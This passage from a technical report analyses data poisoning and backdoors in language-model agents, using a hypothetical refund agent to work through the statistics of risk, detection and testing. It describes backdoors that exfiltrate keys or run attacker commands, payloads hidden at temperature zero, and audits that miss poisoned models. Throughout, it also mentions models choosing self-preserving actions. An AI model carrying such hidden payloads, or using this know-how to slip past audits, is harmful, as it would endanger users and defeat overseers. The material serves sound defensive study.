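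A single case is also weaker evidence of accidental faults in the data than of poisoning. If Fernhill's agent sends a customer's details to an unknown server even once, Fernhill has enough reason to investigate. One refund of the wrong amount is almost no evidence of faulty data, because an agent trained on perfect data would occasionally make the same mistake. Fernhill has to compare error rates over many cases, ideally against those of a model trained without the suspect data.

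The distinction does not always hold when bad examples make up a small part of a larger set. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original experiment with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code.

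That formatting instruction set off the misbehaviour because it resembled the context of the bad examples, although nobody had chosen it as a trigger. The model had learned to misbehave in that context and behave well elsewhere. The clean conversations helped hide the fault, just as the benign examples in SilentCall helped hide the planted backdoor.

The same thing happened with recipes. The researchers used a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes, and only those contained poisonous ingredients. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned when they told it they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip.

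Wang and colleagues found that insecure code caused visible misalignment once it made up 75% of the training set, and that wrong health advice did so at 25%. Those thresholds came from testing with general questions, so they may be too high. An assessor who knows that some of the data was bad should also test the agent on tasks that resemble that data. For Fernhill, that means testing refunds with the same products, wording and layout as the doubtful records.

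### What 2% of bad refund records could do

Suppose Fernhill fine-tunes its agent on 10,000 past refund decisions, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. An agent trained on perfect records would still get 3% of refunds wrong. Suppose also, as a simplification, that the agent copies mistakes at the same rate as they occur in its records.

If the 200 mistakes are typing slips spread evenly over every kind of refund, the error rate for each kind becomes:

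3% + (97% × 2%) = 4.94%

The 97% is the share of refunds that the agent would otherwise have got right.

Now suppose that all 200 mistakes concern opened batteries. Fernhill used to refund these and no longer does, but 200 of the 250 battery records date from before the change. The model therefore learns the old rule from 80% of its battery examples, and its error rate for opened batteries becomes:

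3% + (97% × 80%) = 80.6%

The rate for everything else stays at 3%. In a test of 1,000 refunds with the same mix of cases, Fernhill should expect roughly these numbers of errors:

| Kind of refund | Cases | Perfect records | Mistakes spread evenly | Mistakes all on batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened batteries | 25 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Everything else | 975 | 29 | 48 | 29 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 49 | 49 |

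Both kinds of fault produce the same total number of errors, so Fernhill cannot tell them apart from the overall error rate. The breakdown shows which kind it has and which records need repair. Fernhill would need to correct only 200 battery records, rather than check all 10,000 records as it would if the mistakes were evenly spread.

Setting the temperature to zero affects the two agents differently. Where only 2% of the records are wrong, the right decision is still the most likely, so the copied slips disappear and the error rate returns to about 3%. For opened batteries, the wrong decision is the most likely, so the agent gets all of them wrong and the total rises to about 54 errors.

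A real model would not copy its records so exactly. It might ignore scattered slips, or extend the old battery rule to other opened goods. Fernhill also cannot make the breakdown unless its records show which batteries customers had opened. If the records list them only as "electrical goods", and that category makes up 200 of the 1,000 cases, the agent would get about 25 of the 200 wrong. A manager might easily blame that 13% error rate on the products being complicated.

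## Calculating the risk when a poisoned agent acts unpredictably

Suppose Fernhill's agent has a backdoor, and the payload appears only some of the times the trigger is present. Fernhill would want to know how likely the agent is to do harm in a week or a year. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on whether the agent does many different tasks or repeats the same one. It also helps to know how much a healthy agent's behaviour varies, because people have to distinguish an occasional payload from that normal variation.

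### How much agents vary when nobody has poisoned them

Researchers describe the variation between runs with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which an outcome occurs at least once in k runs, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the share on which it occurs in all k. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k.

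Pass@k became common in tests of models that write code, where a program can check several attempts and keep one that works. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time. Each task has one correct final state of the shop's database. The customer's instructions and the starting database are the same in every run, so results vary because the agent and the model playing the customer generate different text each time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Boisvert and colleagues later used the same benchmark for their data-leak experiments.

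That 25% is still much higher than it would be if all the tasks were equally hard. With a 61% chance of success on every task, GPT-4o would have completed only 1.9% of them eight times out of eight (0.61^8). It must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The success rates of payloads can vary just as much, which changes the risk considerably.

A tester can estimate both measures from a limited number of runs by counting groups of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of one task. There are 120 ways to choose three of the 10 runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29.2%. At least one run succeeded in 119 of them, so the estimate of pass@3 is 99.2%. Cubing the observed 70% success rate would give 34.3% for pass^3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows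 that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because it can count the same run more than once.

GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer agents are much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared ways of using a language model to find the cause of a fault, with three runs per case. For 32% to 36% of cases, agents using a model called Luna succeeded in some runs and failed in others. With a stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7% or 8%. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so Sol's main advantage was that it repeated its successes. A single run with Luna could be misleading, because in one scaffold it scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same cases.

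An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which it labels "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got the same tasks right every time. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and their failures tended to recur on every attempt.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They did not study attacks, but a backdoor that fires every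 time would look perfectly consistent on a measure like this.

Agents may also take the same steps with different details. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and compared the tool calls. On a scale where 1 means identical, consistency averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the arguments (the values an agent gives to a tool). A refund tool's arguments would include the amount and the account to be paid, so two of Fernhill's runs could produce the same list of tool names but send different sums to different people.

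All these averages hide what happens on individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about pass^k, and it applies equally to a payload. An agent could become safer on one kind of request and more dangerous on another while its average stayed the same.

### The chance of at least one harmful act

The simplest case is an agent that meets a stream of different tasks and attempts each one once. Let q be the share of tasks that contain the trigger, and let p be the attack success rate per run. A task then leads to harm with probability qp and passes harmlessly with probability 1 − qp. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them all pass harmlessly is (1 − qp)^n. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore:

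1 − (1 − qp)^n

Suppose Fernhill's agent handles 2,000 requests a week, one request in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the payload appears in 30% of those cases. Each request then has a 0.03% chance of causing a harmful act, and the chance of at least one in a week is 45%. The expected number of harmful acts is nqp, or 0.6 a week and about 31 a year. Over a year, the chance of at least one is so close to 100% that the expected number is more useful.

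This version of the formula leaves out payloads that appear without the trigger. If f is the false trigger rate, the chance of harm per task becomes qp + (1 − q)f. When triggers are rare, even a tiny f can cause more harm than the backdoor's intended use. If f were 0.06%, the highest rate that Hu and colleagues measured on tasks without the rare string, Fernhill's weekly chance of harm would rise from 45% to 83%, and about two-thirds of the harmful acts would happen without the trigger. Those extra harmful acts would also make the backdoor easier to find.

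The trigger frequency q is often the hardest part to estimate because it can differ enormously between users. If the trigger is a rare string, q depends on where the attacker manages to place it. For the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment, q would be close to zero for most people and high for staff at the company named in the path. An average over all users would greatly understate the risk to that company.

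### Repeating the same task

The calculation changes if the agent attempts one task many times, for example when a customer keeps resubmitting a request or a scaffold retries after an error. Suppose the trigger is present in task i and the payload appears with probability pᵢ in each run. The chance that it appears at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n. For a whole set of tasks, a tester has to calculate this for each task and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu point out that putting the average p into the formula generally gives a different answer.

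A hypothetical example with two tasks shows why. In the middle column, both tasks have a 10% chance of producing the payload per run. In the last column, one has a 20% chance and the other has none, so the average is still 10%.

| Runs of each task | Both tasks at 10% | One task at 20%, the other at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 44.6% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50.0% |

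More runs add no risk to the task that had none, and they soon add little to the chance of at least one payload on the risky task, because most of the later payloads appear after that task has already produced one. The figure in the last column can therefore never exceed 50%, the share of tasks with any risk. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^n flattens as p grows, so averaging its values across tasks gives a lower result than applying it to the average p, unless every pᵢ is the same (Jensen's inequality). Unevenness across tasks has the opposite effect on pass^k and raises it, which is why GPT-4o's pass^8 was 25% rather than 1.9%.

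Unevenness makes no difference, however, when the task is chosen at random for each run. If a coin toss decides which of the two tasks to run, the chance of the payload in a single run is 10% in both columns. After ten such runs, the chance of at least one payload is 65.1% in both. A backdoor confined to a few kinds of request may therefore look minor when a tester reruns the same requests, but to a business that receives new requests all day, it is just as dangerous as an evenly spread backdoor with the same average rate.

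The same distinction affects how precisely a test can measure the average rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and an average success rate of 48%. If a tester wrongly treats the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 2.5 percentage points. Allowing for differences between tasks raises it to 7.3 points. Running the same 20 tasks more often would barely reduce that, because most of the uncertainty is about untested tasks.

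### What the 32-run results show

Hu and colleagues report the share of runs and the share of tasks in which their backdoored terminal agents produced the payload, so we can check whether the risk was even across tasks. They tested the rare-string trigger on 1,000 tasks, with 32 runs of each. For one of their 4-billion-parameter models, trained on the largest dose of stated rules, the payload appeared in 3.96% of runs. If every task had carried that same risk per run, the payload would have appeared at least once on about 73% of tasks, but it did so on only 20.0%.

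A rate of 3.96% amounts to about 1,270 payloads in 32,000 runs. They all came from 200 of the 1,000 tasks, which averaged a little over six payloads in 32 runs, or about 20%. A model in which a fifth of the tasks carry a 20% risk and the rest carry none fits both published figures almost exactly. Some of the other 800 tasks probably carry a small risk too, since a task with a 1% risk would show no payload in 32 runs about 72% of the time. But the fault was clearly concentrated in some tasks.

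The table makes the same comparison for each rare-string model that Hu and colleagues trained with a single seed at a lower dose, where the rate per run was at least 0.04%. The percentages per run are rounded, so the calculated values in the last two rows are approximate.

| Model and dose | Payload per run | Over 32 runs, if every task had equal risk | Over 32 runs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, about 500,000 documents | 3.96% | 72.6% | 20.0% |
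| 1.7 billion, 50,000 documents | 2.24% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 2,500 documents | 0.07% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion, 50,000 documents | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The first two models have almost the same rate over 32 runs, but one produced the payload nearly twice as often per run. A buyer who saw only the last column would think they were equally dangerous. The calculated and observed figures are closer in the bottom rows, largely because the payload was so rare that it appeared twice in few tasks.

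Hu and colleagues chose the 32-run measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is a good reason to look beyond a single run, but the 20.0% describes 32 attempts at the same task, and different users bring different tasks. If 32 people each gave the first model in the table a new task of the same kind, with the trigger present, the chance of at least one payload would be the 73% from the calculation. The published figure can therefore understate the risk to a busy service.

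The file-path trigger was much more reliable. Across the three largest models, it produced a payload in an average of 50.9% of runs, and at least once in 32 runs for 92.7% of tasks. If every task had a 50.9% risk on each run, almost none would get through 32 runs without a payload, yet 7.3% did. Even a strong backdoor seems not to affect some tasks. These figures average models with different rates, so they are less suitable for a precise calculation than a single model's results.

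At the lowest dose in the table, 2,500 documents, the payload appeared in only 0.07% of runs. This is the result that makes a rare payload easiest to dismiss. But over 1,000 new tasks that all contain the trigger, the chance of at least one payload is:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000 ≈ 50%

If only one task in 100 contained the trigger, it would take 100,000 tasks to reach the same 50% chance. A large service could process that many in a day, but a tester who tried 100 triggered tasks once each would have a 93% chance of seeing nothing. The 50% is rough because it rests on about 22 payloads from 14 tasks, all produced by one model.

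Post-training can make ordinary skills more consistent, but Hu and colleagues' results show no such general effect on the payload. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, its average success rate on banking tasks had risen from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across the whole benchmark, the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 runs had hardly changed, so it had mostly become more dependable at things it could already do. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning moved the payload's rate per run from 48.3% to 50.9% for the file path and from 2.3% to 1.8% for the rare string.

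### What a test at temperature zero can miss

Testers often set the temperature to zero to make results easier to repeat but, as with the file agent, this can hide an action that is regularly the agent's second most likely choice. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and never tested at zero, so all their rates describe an agent that samples its words.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the 200 affected tasks each had exactly a 20% chance of the payload at a temperature of 0.7, and that one token decided between the payload and a single harmless command. The harmless command, with an 80% chance, would have the higher score, so at temperature zero the agent would choose it every time. The tester would record an attack success rate of 0% however many times they repeated the test. Customers using the same model at 0.7 would still face the 73% chance of at least one payload in 32 new triggered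 tasks. Under the softmax formula, raising the temperature to 1 would increase the payload's chance on each affected task from 20% to 27%.

Testing at temperature zero can also exaggerate the rate. Suppose the payload has a 20% chance and five harmless commands share the remaining 80% equally, at 16% each. At temperature zero the agent picks the most likely command, so it would produce the payload every time. A tester therefore can't infer the rate in normal use from a result at temperature zero, and has to test with the settings that customers will use.

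Like temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens affects the risk. At each step, Hu and colleagues kept at most the 20 most likely tokens, and of those only as many as were needed to make up 95% of the probability. A payload that has to begin with a discarded token can never appear under these settings, but it could appear in a service that keeps more tokens.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that raising the temperature can spread risk over more tasks without raising the average risk. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled each request 49 times at each of many temperature settings. The share of single attempts that succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others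 went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 392 attempts, the number used by one of the attack methods they examined, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Their experiment concerned models that comply with harmful requests, without any backdoor, but the same arithmetic applies. If temperature spread a payload's risk in this way, a customer who retried one task would be more likely to encounter it, while a company with a steady flow of new tasks would see about as many payloads as before.

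### Long runs and shared causes

An agent working for hours may take hundreds of steps, and each step could produce a payload. If each step independently had the same chance h of producing one, the chance of at least one payload in m steps would be 1 − (1 − h)^m. If h is 0.1%, that chance is 18% over 200 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Real steps are rarely independent, because everything the agent has read and done remains in the text it works from. Once it has read a trigger, the trigger usually stays there for the rest of the run. An agent that has already produced a payload may be more likely to produce another, since its own earlier command now serves as an example, and a run of harmless commands may have the opposite effect. The exact formula therefore uses a separate chance for each step:

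P(no harm) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₘ)

Each h is the chance of harm at that step, given that all the earlier steps were harmless. Independence merely lets a tester replace these chances with a single number.

Calculating the risk of a run from the average risk per step, as if the steps were independent, can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps per run. In 10% of runs it reads the trigger at the start, and each step then has a 5% chance of producing the payload. The other runs have no risk. The average risk per step is 0.5%, and treating the steps as independent gives a 39% chance of harm per run. The true figure is just under 10%, because payloads occur only in the runs where the agent reads the trigger. Both methods give the same expected number of payloads, one for every two runs. But the payloads arrive about five at a time, so an affected customer suffers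 far more harm than that average implies.

Hu and colleagues' rates do not show what happens over a long run, because each of their tests generated at most 256 tokens. Multiplying out their rates over hundreds of steps would assume that the steps are independent, which is in doubt. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that separate runs may be linked too, so pass^k may differ from the single-run rate raised to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu assume independent runs and leave linked ones to future work.

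A date trigger like SilentCall's makes runs extremely correlated. The trigger frequency is zero for every customer before the chosen year and close to one for every customer after it, so an average over the whole period would not describe either part. A popular web page containing a trigger could have a similar effect on a smaller scale by reaching many agents on the same day.

All the runs also share one unknown, which is whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose Fernhill thinks there is a 5% chance that it does. With the earlier figures of 2,000 requests a week and a 0.03% risk per request, Fernhill should expect about 31 harmful acts in a year if the backdoor exists, so the chance of any harm that year is about 5%. Multiplying the 5% into the risk for each request would give 79%, which is wrong because the model is either poisoned for all requests or for none. A small chance of many harmful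 acts calls for different precautions than a steady rate of accidents.

### Whether unpredictability compounds the risk

There is a good case that unpredictable behaviour makes poisoned data more dangerous because people take longer to find the harm. The case that it makes harm more frequent is mixed, and the case that it makes each harmful act more damaging is weak.

A backdoor can be dangerous without randomness. SilentCall worked on almost every triggered request at temperature zero, and a little randomness would, if anything, have made the attack fail against some victims.

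Experiments on code summarisers, models that write short descriptions of code, support this more directly. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 Java functions. In the poisoned examples, they inserted a line of code as a trigger and replaced the correct description with a fixed, misleading sentence. The trigger was either the same line every time, a line that varied within a pattern, or one that a model generated to suit the surrounding code.

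When only five functions (0.05% of the examples) were poisoned, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 lowered the attack success rate for every model and trigger type. For CodeT5, the rate nearly halved with two of the three trigger types. The rate was highest when the model always took the top-scoring token. Letting it choose between the top two tokens produced, on average, about half the reduction that came from letting it choose among 50. The false trigger rate did not change significantly.

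At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5%, temperature barely affected the attack success rate, which stayed above 94%. With that much poison, the payload's tokens scored so far above the alternatives that sampling seldom picked anything else. Wang and colleagues recommend using the highest temperature that suits the work. Their results suggest this would help only against a weakly learned backdoor, and Fernhill would not know whether its backdoor was weakly learned.

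Halving the rate at which a backdoor's trigger produces its payload may barely reduce the chance of at least one payload. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, that chance over ten triggered tasks would fall only from 99.99% to 97%. The expected number of payloads would still halve, which matters if each one costs money.

The result may not apply fully to agents, either. An attack on a summariser counted as successful only if the output matched the planted sentence exactly, so one differently sampled word made it fail. Hu and colleagues accepted several versions of the command. More importantly, their rare-string payload appeared in only about 4% of runs at best, so a harmless command probably had a higher chance on most tasks. Raising the temperature could then increase the payload's chance instead of reducing it. They used only one temperature, so their results can't show which happens.

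If a company runs each task only once, its risk depends on the average rate of harm, regardless of how random the agent's behaviour is. Suppose one agent always does harm on a tenth of triggered tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of doing harm on any triggered task. Over ten new triggered tasks chosen at random, both have a 65% chance of at least one harmful act. If someone instead picks one triggered task at random and runs it ten times, the first agent has a 10% chance of doing harm, while the second has a 65% chance of doing harm at least once. Randomness can therefore raise the chance of at least one harmful act when tasks are retried.

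The argument for compounding is strongest for detection, but it needs an extra step. Suppose that somebody notices each harmful act with probability d, independently of the others. On average, the agent will then do 1/d harmful acts, including the first one that somebody notices. The attack success rate doesn't affect this average. If d is 10%, the average is ten acts, whether the payload appears on every triggered task or on 4% of them. The less reliable backdoor survives for longer, about 250 triggered tasks instead of ten, but does no more harm on average before somebody discovers it.

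Unpredictability adds to the total only if it also makes each harmful act harder to notice or believe, which seems likely. Suppose a customer complains and an engineer at Fernhill reruns the request five times. If the payload appears in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that all five look normal. The engineer knows that the agent's behaviour often varies for innocent reasons, so may close the complaint as a one-off. If such dismissals reduced d from 10% to 2%, the agent would do an average of 50 harmful acts before discovery instead of ten. None of these studies measured how people respond to such complaints, so the size of this effect is a guess.

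Randomness can also help a tester. Sampling reveals second-choice actions that greedy decoding hides, and an agent that takes different paths across runs has more chances to encounter a trigger the tester didn't expect.

The damage depends mostly on what the payload does and what the agent has permission to do. The attacker's program in Hu and colleagues' experiment would do the same harm each time it ran, whether it ran in 4% of cases or 50%. Randomness affects the damage more when the faulty action can vary from run to run. If an agent has learned a bad refund rule and its arguments vary as much as Yagubyan found, one run might overpay a customer by £5 and another by £150.

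Rabanser and colleagues measure frequency and severity separately, then calculate risk by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They score severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that makes low-severity mistakes on 10% of tasks has a risk of 0.025, as does one that makes the most serious kind on 2.5%. Fernhill might tolerate the first agent if its mistakes were small overpayments, but not the second if it leaked customers' details. For this reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where good behaviour on 99% of tasks could hide a catastrophe on the remaining 1%.

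## Testing a model for a fault that shows only sometimes

Fernhill's risk calculations assumed a backdoor with a known success rate. A tester instead has to estimate the risk from a set of runs, usually without knowing whether a backdoor exists. A single forbidden action shows that the agent has a fault. A test with no forbidden actions is harder to interpret, because the fault may be rare or may appear only under conditions that the test didn't include.

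### Planning the test

1. Define the forbidden action so that a program can recognise it. For Fernhill, it might be sending customer data to an address outside an approved list, or paying a refund above £50 without approval. The program should check the tool calls, because SilentCall's models never mentioned the theft in their replies at temperature zero.
2. Match the deployed settings, including the adapter, instructions, tools, temperature and rule for discarding unlikely tokens. If Fernhill uses a compressed copy of the model, it should test that copy. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever compresses and republishes a model could add a backdoor while doing so. Imitation tools can return realistic replies without paying or emailing anyone.
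3. Vary the contexts. Change the date, language, customer, product and file names, and put some of the changes in the tools' replies, since an agent can meet a trigger there too.
4. Repeat the runs, mostly on different tasks, and fix the number in advance. A tester who stops whenever the results look good will tend to report too low a risk.
5. Report how many runs and tasks the test included, which contexts it covered, and an upper bound on the rate of forbidden actions. "None found" could describe ten runs or ten thousand.

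### The rule of three

If the payload appears with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the upper bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no fault in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its fault rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%.

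After 3,000 clean runs, Fernhill could report a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful acts. At 2,000 requests a week, that still allows for an average of two harmful acts a week. The bound does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, one test in twenty of this size would still find no harmful acts.

The same formula gives the size of test that has a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once:

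| Case | Chance of the payload per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill's imagined backdoor, with the trigger in every request | 30% | 9 |
| Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor, largest model and dose, one seed | 3.96% | 75 |
| Their model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents | 0.07% | About 4,300 |
| Fernhill's imagined backdoor, with the trigger in one request in 1,000 | 0.03% | About 10,000 |

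All 4,300 runs in the third row must contain the trigger. These figures are also correct only if the checking program detects every payload. If it detected only half, the tester would need twice as many runs.

Counting failures over repeated runs stops being useful when a fault is very rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when the true probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of runs, the observed rate is almost always zero. A test of a few thousand runs therefore can't distinguish a one-in-ten-billion fault from one ten billion times rarer.

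### Test size and trigger coverage

The rule of three assumes that each run is a new sample of the work the agent will do, so it doesn't apply to repeated runs of a few tasks. In Hu and colleagues' model trained on 2,500 documents, the payload appeared on only 14 of 1,000 triggered tasks. A tester who chose ten of those tasks and ran each 430 times, for 4,300 runs in total, would have an 87% chance of missing all 14. The rule would apply if the tester ran 4,300 different tasks once each. Reruns are more useful after a tester sees something suspicious, to measure how often it recurs.

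More runs don't help if the trigger never occurs in the test, as in the clean tests of Hu and colleagues' models. A million clean runs would give a very low upper bound on the false trigger rate but no information about the attack success rate.

When the trigger is unknown, a tester has to choose between testing many contexts lightly and a few thoroughly. With 4,500 runs, Fernhill could try 500 contexts nine times each. If one of those contexts triggered a backdoor that fired 30% of the time, nine runs would have a 95% chance of catching it. Or Fernhill could use nearly all the runs on one context and look for a fault that appears there only 0.07% of the time. The first plan is usually better for finding a planted backdoor, since an attacker wants the payload to appear reliably. SilentCall worked on almost every triggered request, so a few runs with the agent's date set to each of the next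 ten years would almost certainly have exposed it.

Backdoors that need several triggers at once, in different parts of the prompt, are harder to test for. With 30 conditions to vary, there are 435 possible pairs, and testing each pair nine times would take 3,915 runs. This approach can't find a trigger made of rare characters, because nobody would think to include it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

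Counting payloads loses information, because a request with a 1% chance of causing harm and one with no chance will usually both look harmless in a single run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance for each request and uses the highest values to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more requests.

The elicitation probability is the chance that a given request produces a harmful output. A tester can estimate it by running the request many times and counting how often that output appears. If the harmful output is a specific piece of text and the tester can read the model's token probabilities, the tester can instead supply the request followed by that text and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of the text's tokens. This takes much less computation and can measure a one-in-a-million chance without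 a million runs.

Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow a predictable pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for large scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests. In practice, this means that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The table uses invented numbers and takes the line from two points instead of ten scores:

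| Requests | Chance of harm from the worst request | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 test requests would be likely to cause harm in a single run, but the forecast predicts a request that causes harm about once in 60 runs.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In another experiment,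 they varied an assistant's instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the assistant was answering multiple-choice questions, and an agent with real tools might behave differently.

The method assumes that test requests have the same mix as requests after release. If a model has a backdoor and no test request contains the trigger, the ten highest scores give no information about what the trigger does, and the risk could jump from almost zero to 99% on a request that contains it. The method suits faults whose risk varies gradually between requests, such as a bad refund rule that affects some products more than others. The ten scores can also vary by chance, so a second sample may give a noticeably different forecast.

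*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a sampling method that could supply more accurate elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. Testers can also keep rewriting prompts until the agent misbehaves. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find behaviour too rare to matter, or may miss a real problem because the testers looked in the wrong place. The search can prove that a fault exists, but its runs don't belong in the count for the rule of three.

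### Raising the temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues found a way to expose SilentCall without knowing its trigger. They gave the models ordinary requests with earlier dates, raised the temperature far above normal, and looked for the command that sends out passwords and keys.

The softmax formula explains why this could work. Suppose that, without the trigger, the choice between a harmless command and the payload depends on one token, and the payload has a 0.1% chance at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio of their probabilities, so 1 to 999 becomes about 1 to 32, and the payload's chance rises to about 3.1%. Real commands take many tokens and have many alternatives, so the actual rise will not match this calculation exactly.

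The researchers tested six poisoned models on 1,000 untriggered requests, sampling ten responses per request from each model at temperatures above zero. For comparison, they trained a benign model of each size on the same conversations without the poisoned half, and sampled three responses per request from each benign model at the two highest temperatures.

| Temperature | Payload rate in the six poisoned models | Payload rate in the two benign models |
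|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00–0.60% | 0.00% |
| 1.5 | 0.98–2.54% | 0.00% |
| 2.0 | 2.06–4.12% | 0.00% |

The researchers propose flagging a model if the payload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 samples at a temperature of 2. Every poisoned model exceeded this threshold, and the lowest count was 62 payloads. The benign models produced none in 12,000 samples across the two highest temperatures, so the researchers use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound of 0.025% on their payload rate. This calculation treats the samples as independent, although they reuse the same 1,000 requests.

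The probe's main weakness is that the researchers knew which command to look for, so they could search the output for text that appeared in every poisoned example. A benign model that had never seen this text had almost no chance of producing it, so its clean result was nearly guaranteed. A real tester would need a general way to recognise suspicious commands, and at a temperature of 2 even a healthy agent makes odd mistakes. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using the classifier from their runtime monitor, but they did not test it in the probe. Used alone at ordinary settings, that classifier also flagged about 16% of legitimate commands, so false alarms could easily hide a leak of 2% to 4%.

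An attacker might also make the backdoor leak less. Reinforcement learning reduced the leak somewhat in these models, but not enough to hide it. All six backdoors came from fine-tuning on one payload, so the results may not apply to a backdoor learned from web text.

A high sampling temperature helps only when a tester is looking for leaks without the trigger. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time at temperatures up to 1.2, but at 2 the rate fell to 58% in one model. A tester with a good guess at the trigger should therefore try it at the deployed settings first.

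### Comparing parameters and benchmark scores

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor from the model's parameters. Any fine-tuning changes them, so the auditor has to judge whether the suspect model has changed more than it should have. To do this, the auditor needs the original base model and a benign model trained with the same recipe as the suspect.

For each block of parameters, the researchers compared the values before and after fine-tuning using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of values below the cut-off before fine-tuning and the share below it afterwards. They used the largest statistic from any block as the model's overall result. For the models with 4 billion parameters, this was 0.0067 for the poisoned model and 0.0030 for the benign one, a ratio of 2.20. For the models with 8 billion,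 it was 0.0410 for the poisoned model and 0.0280 for the benign one, a ratio of 1.46.

The poisoned models had trained for about twice as many steps, because their dataset was twice as large. When the researchers compared models after almost the same number of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger. They suggest 1.3 as a warning level, so the audit would miss the larger model on this measure. A comparison of internal activity distinguished the larger models, with a ratio of 1.20, but gave only 1.04 for the smaller ones.

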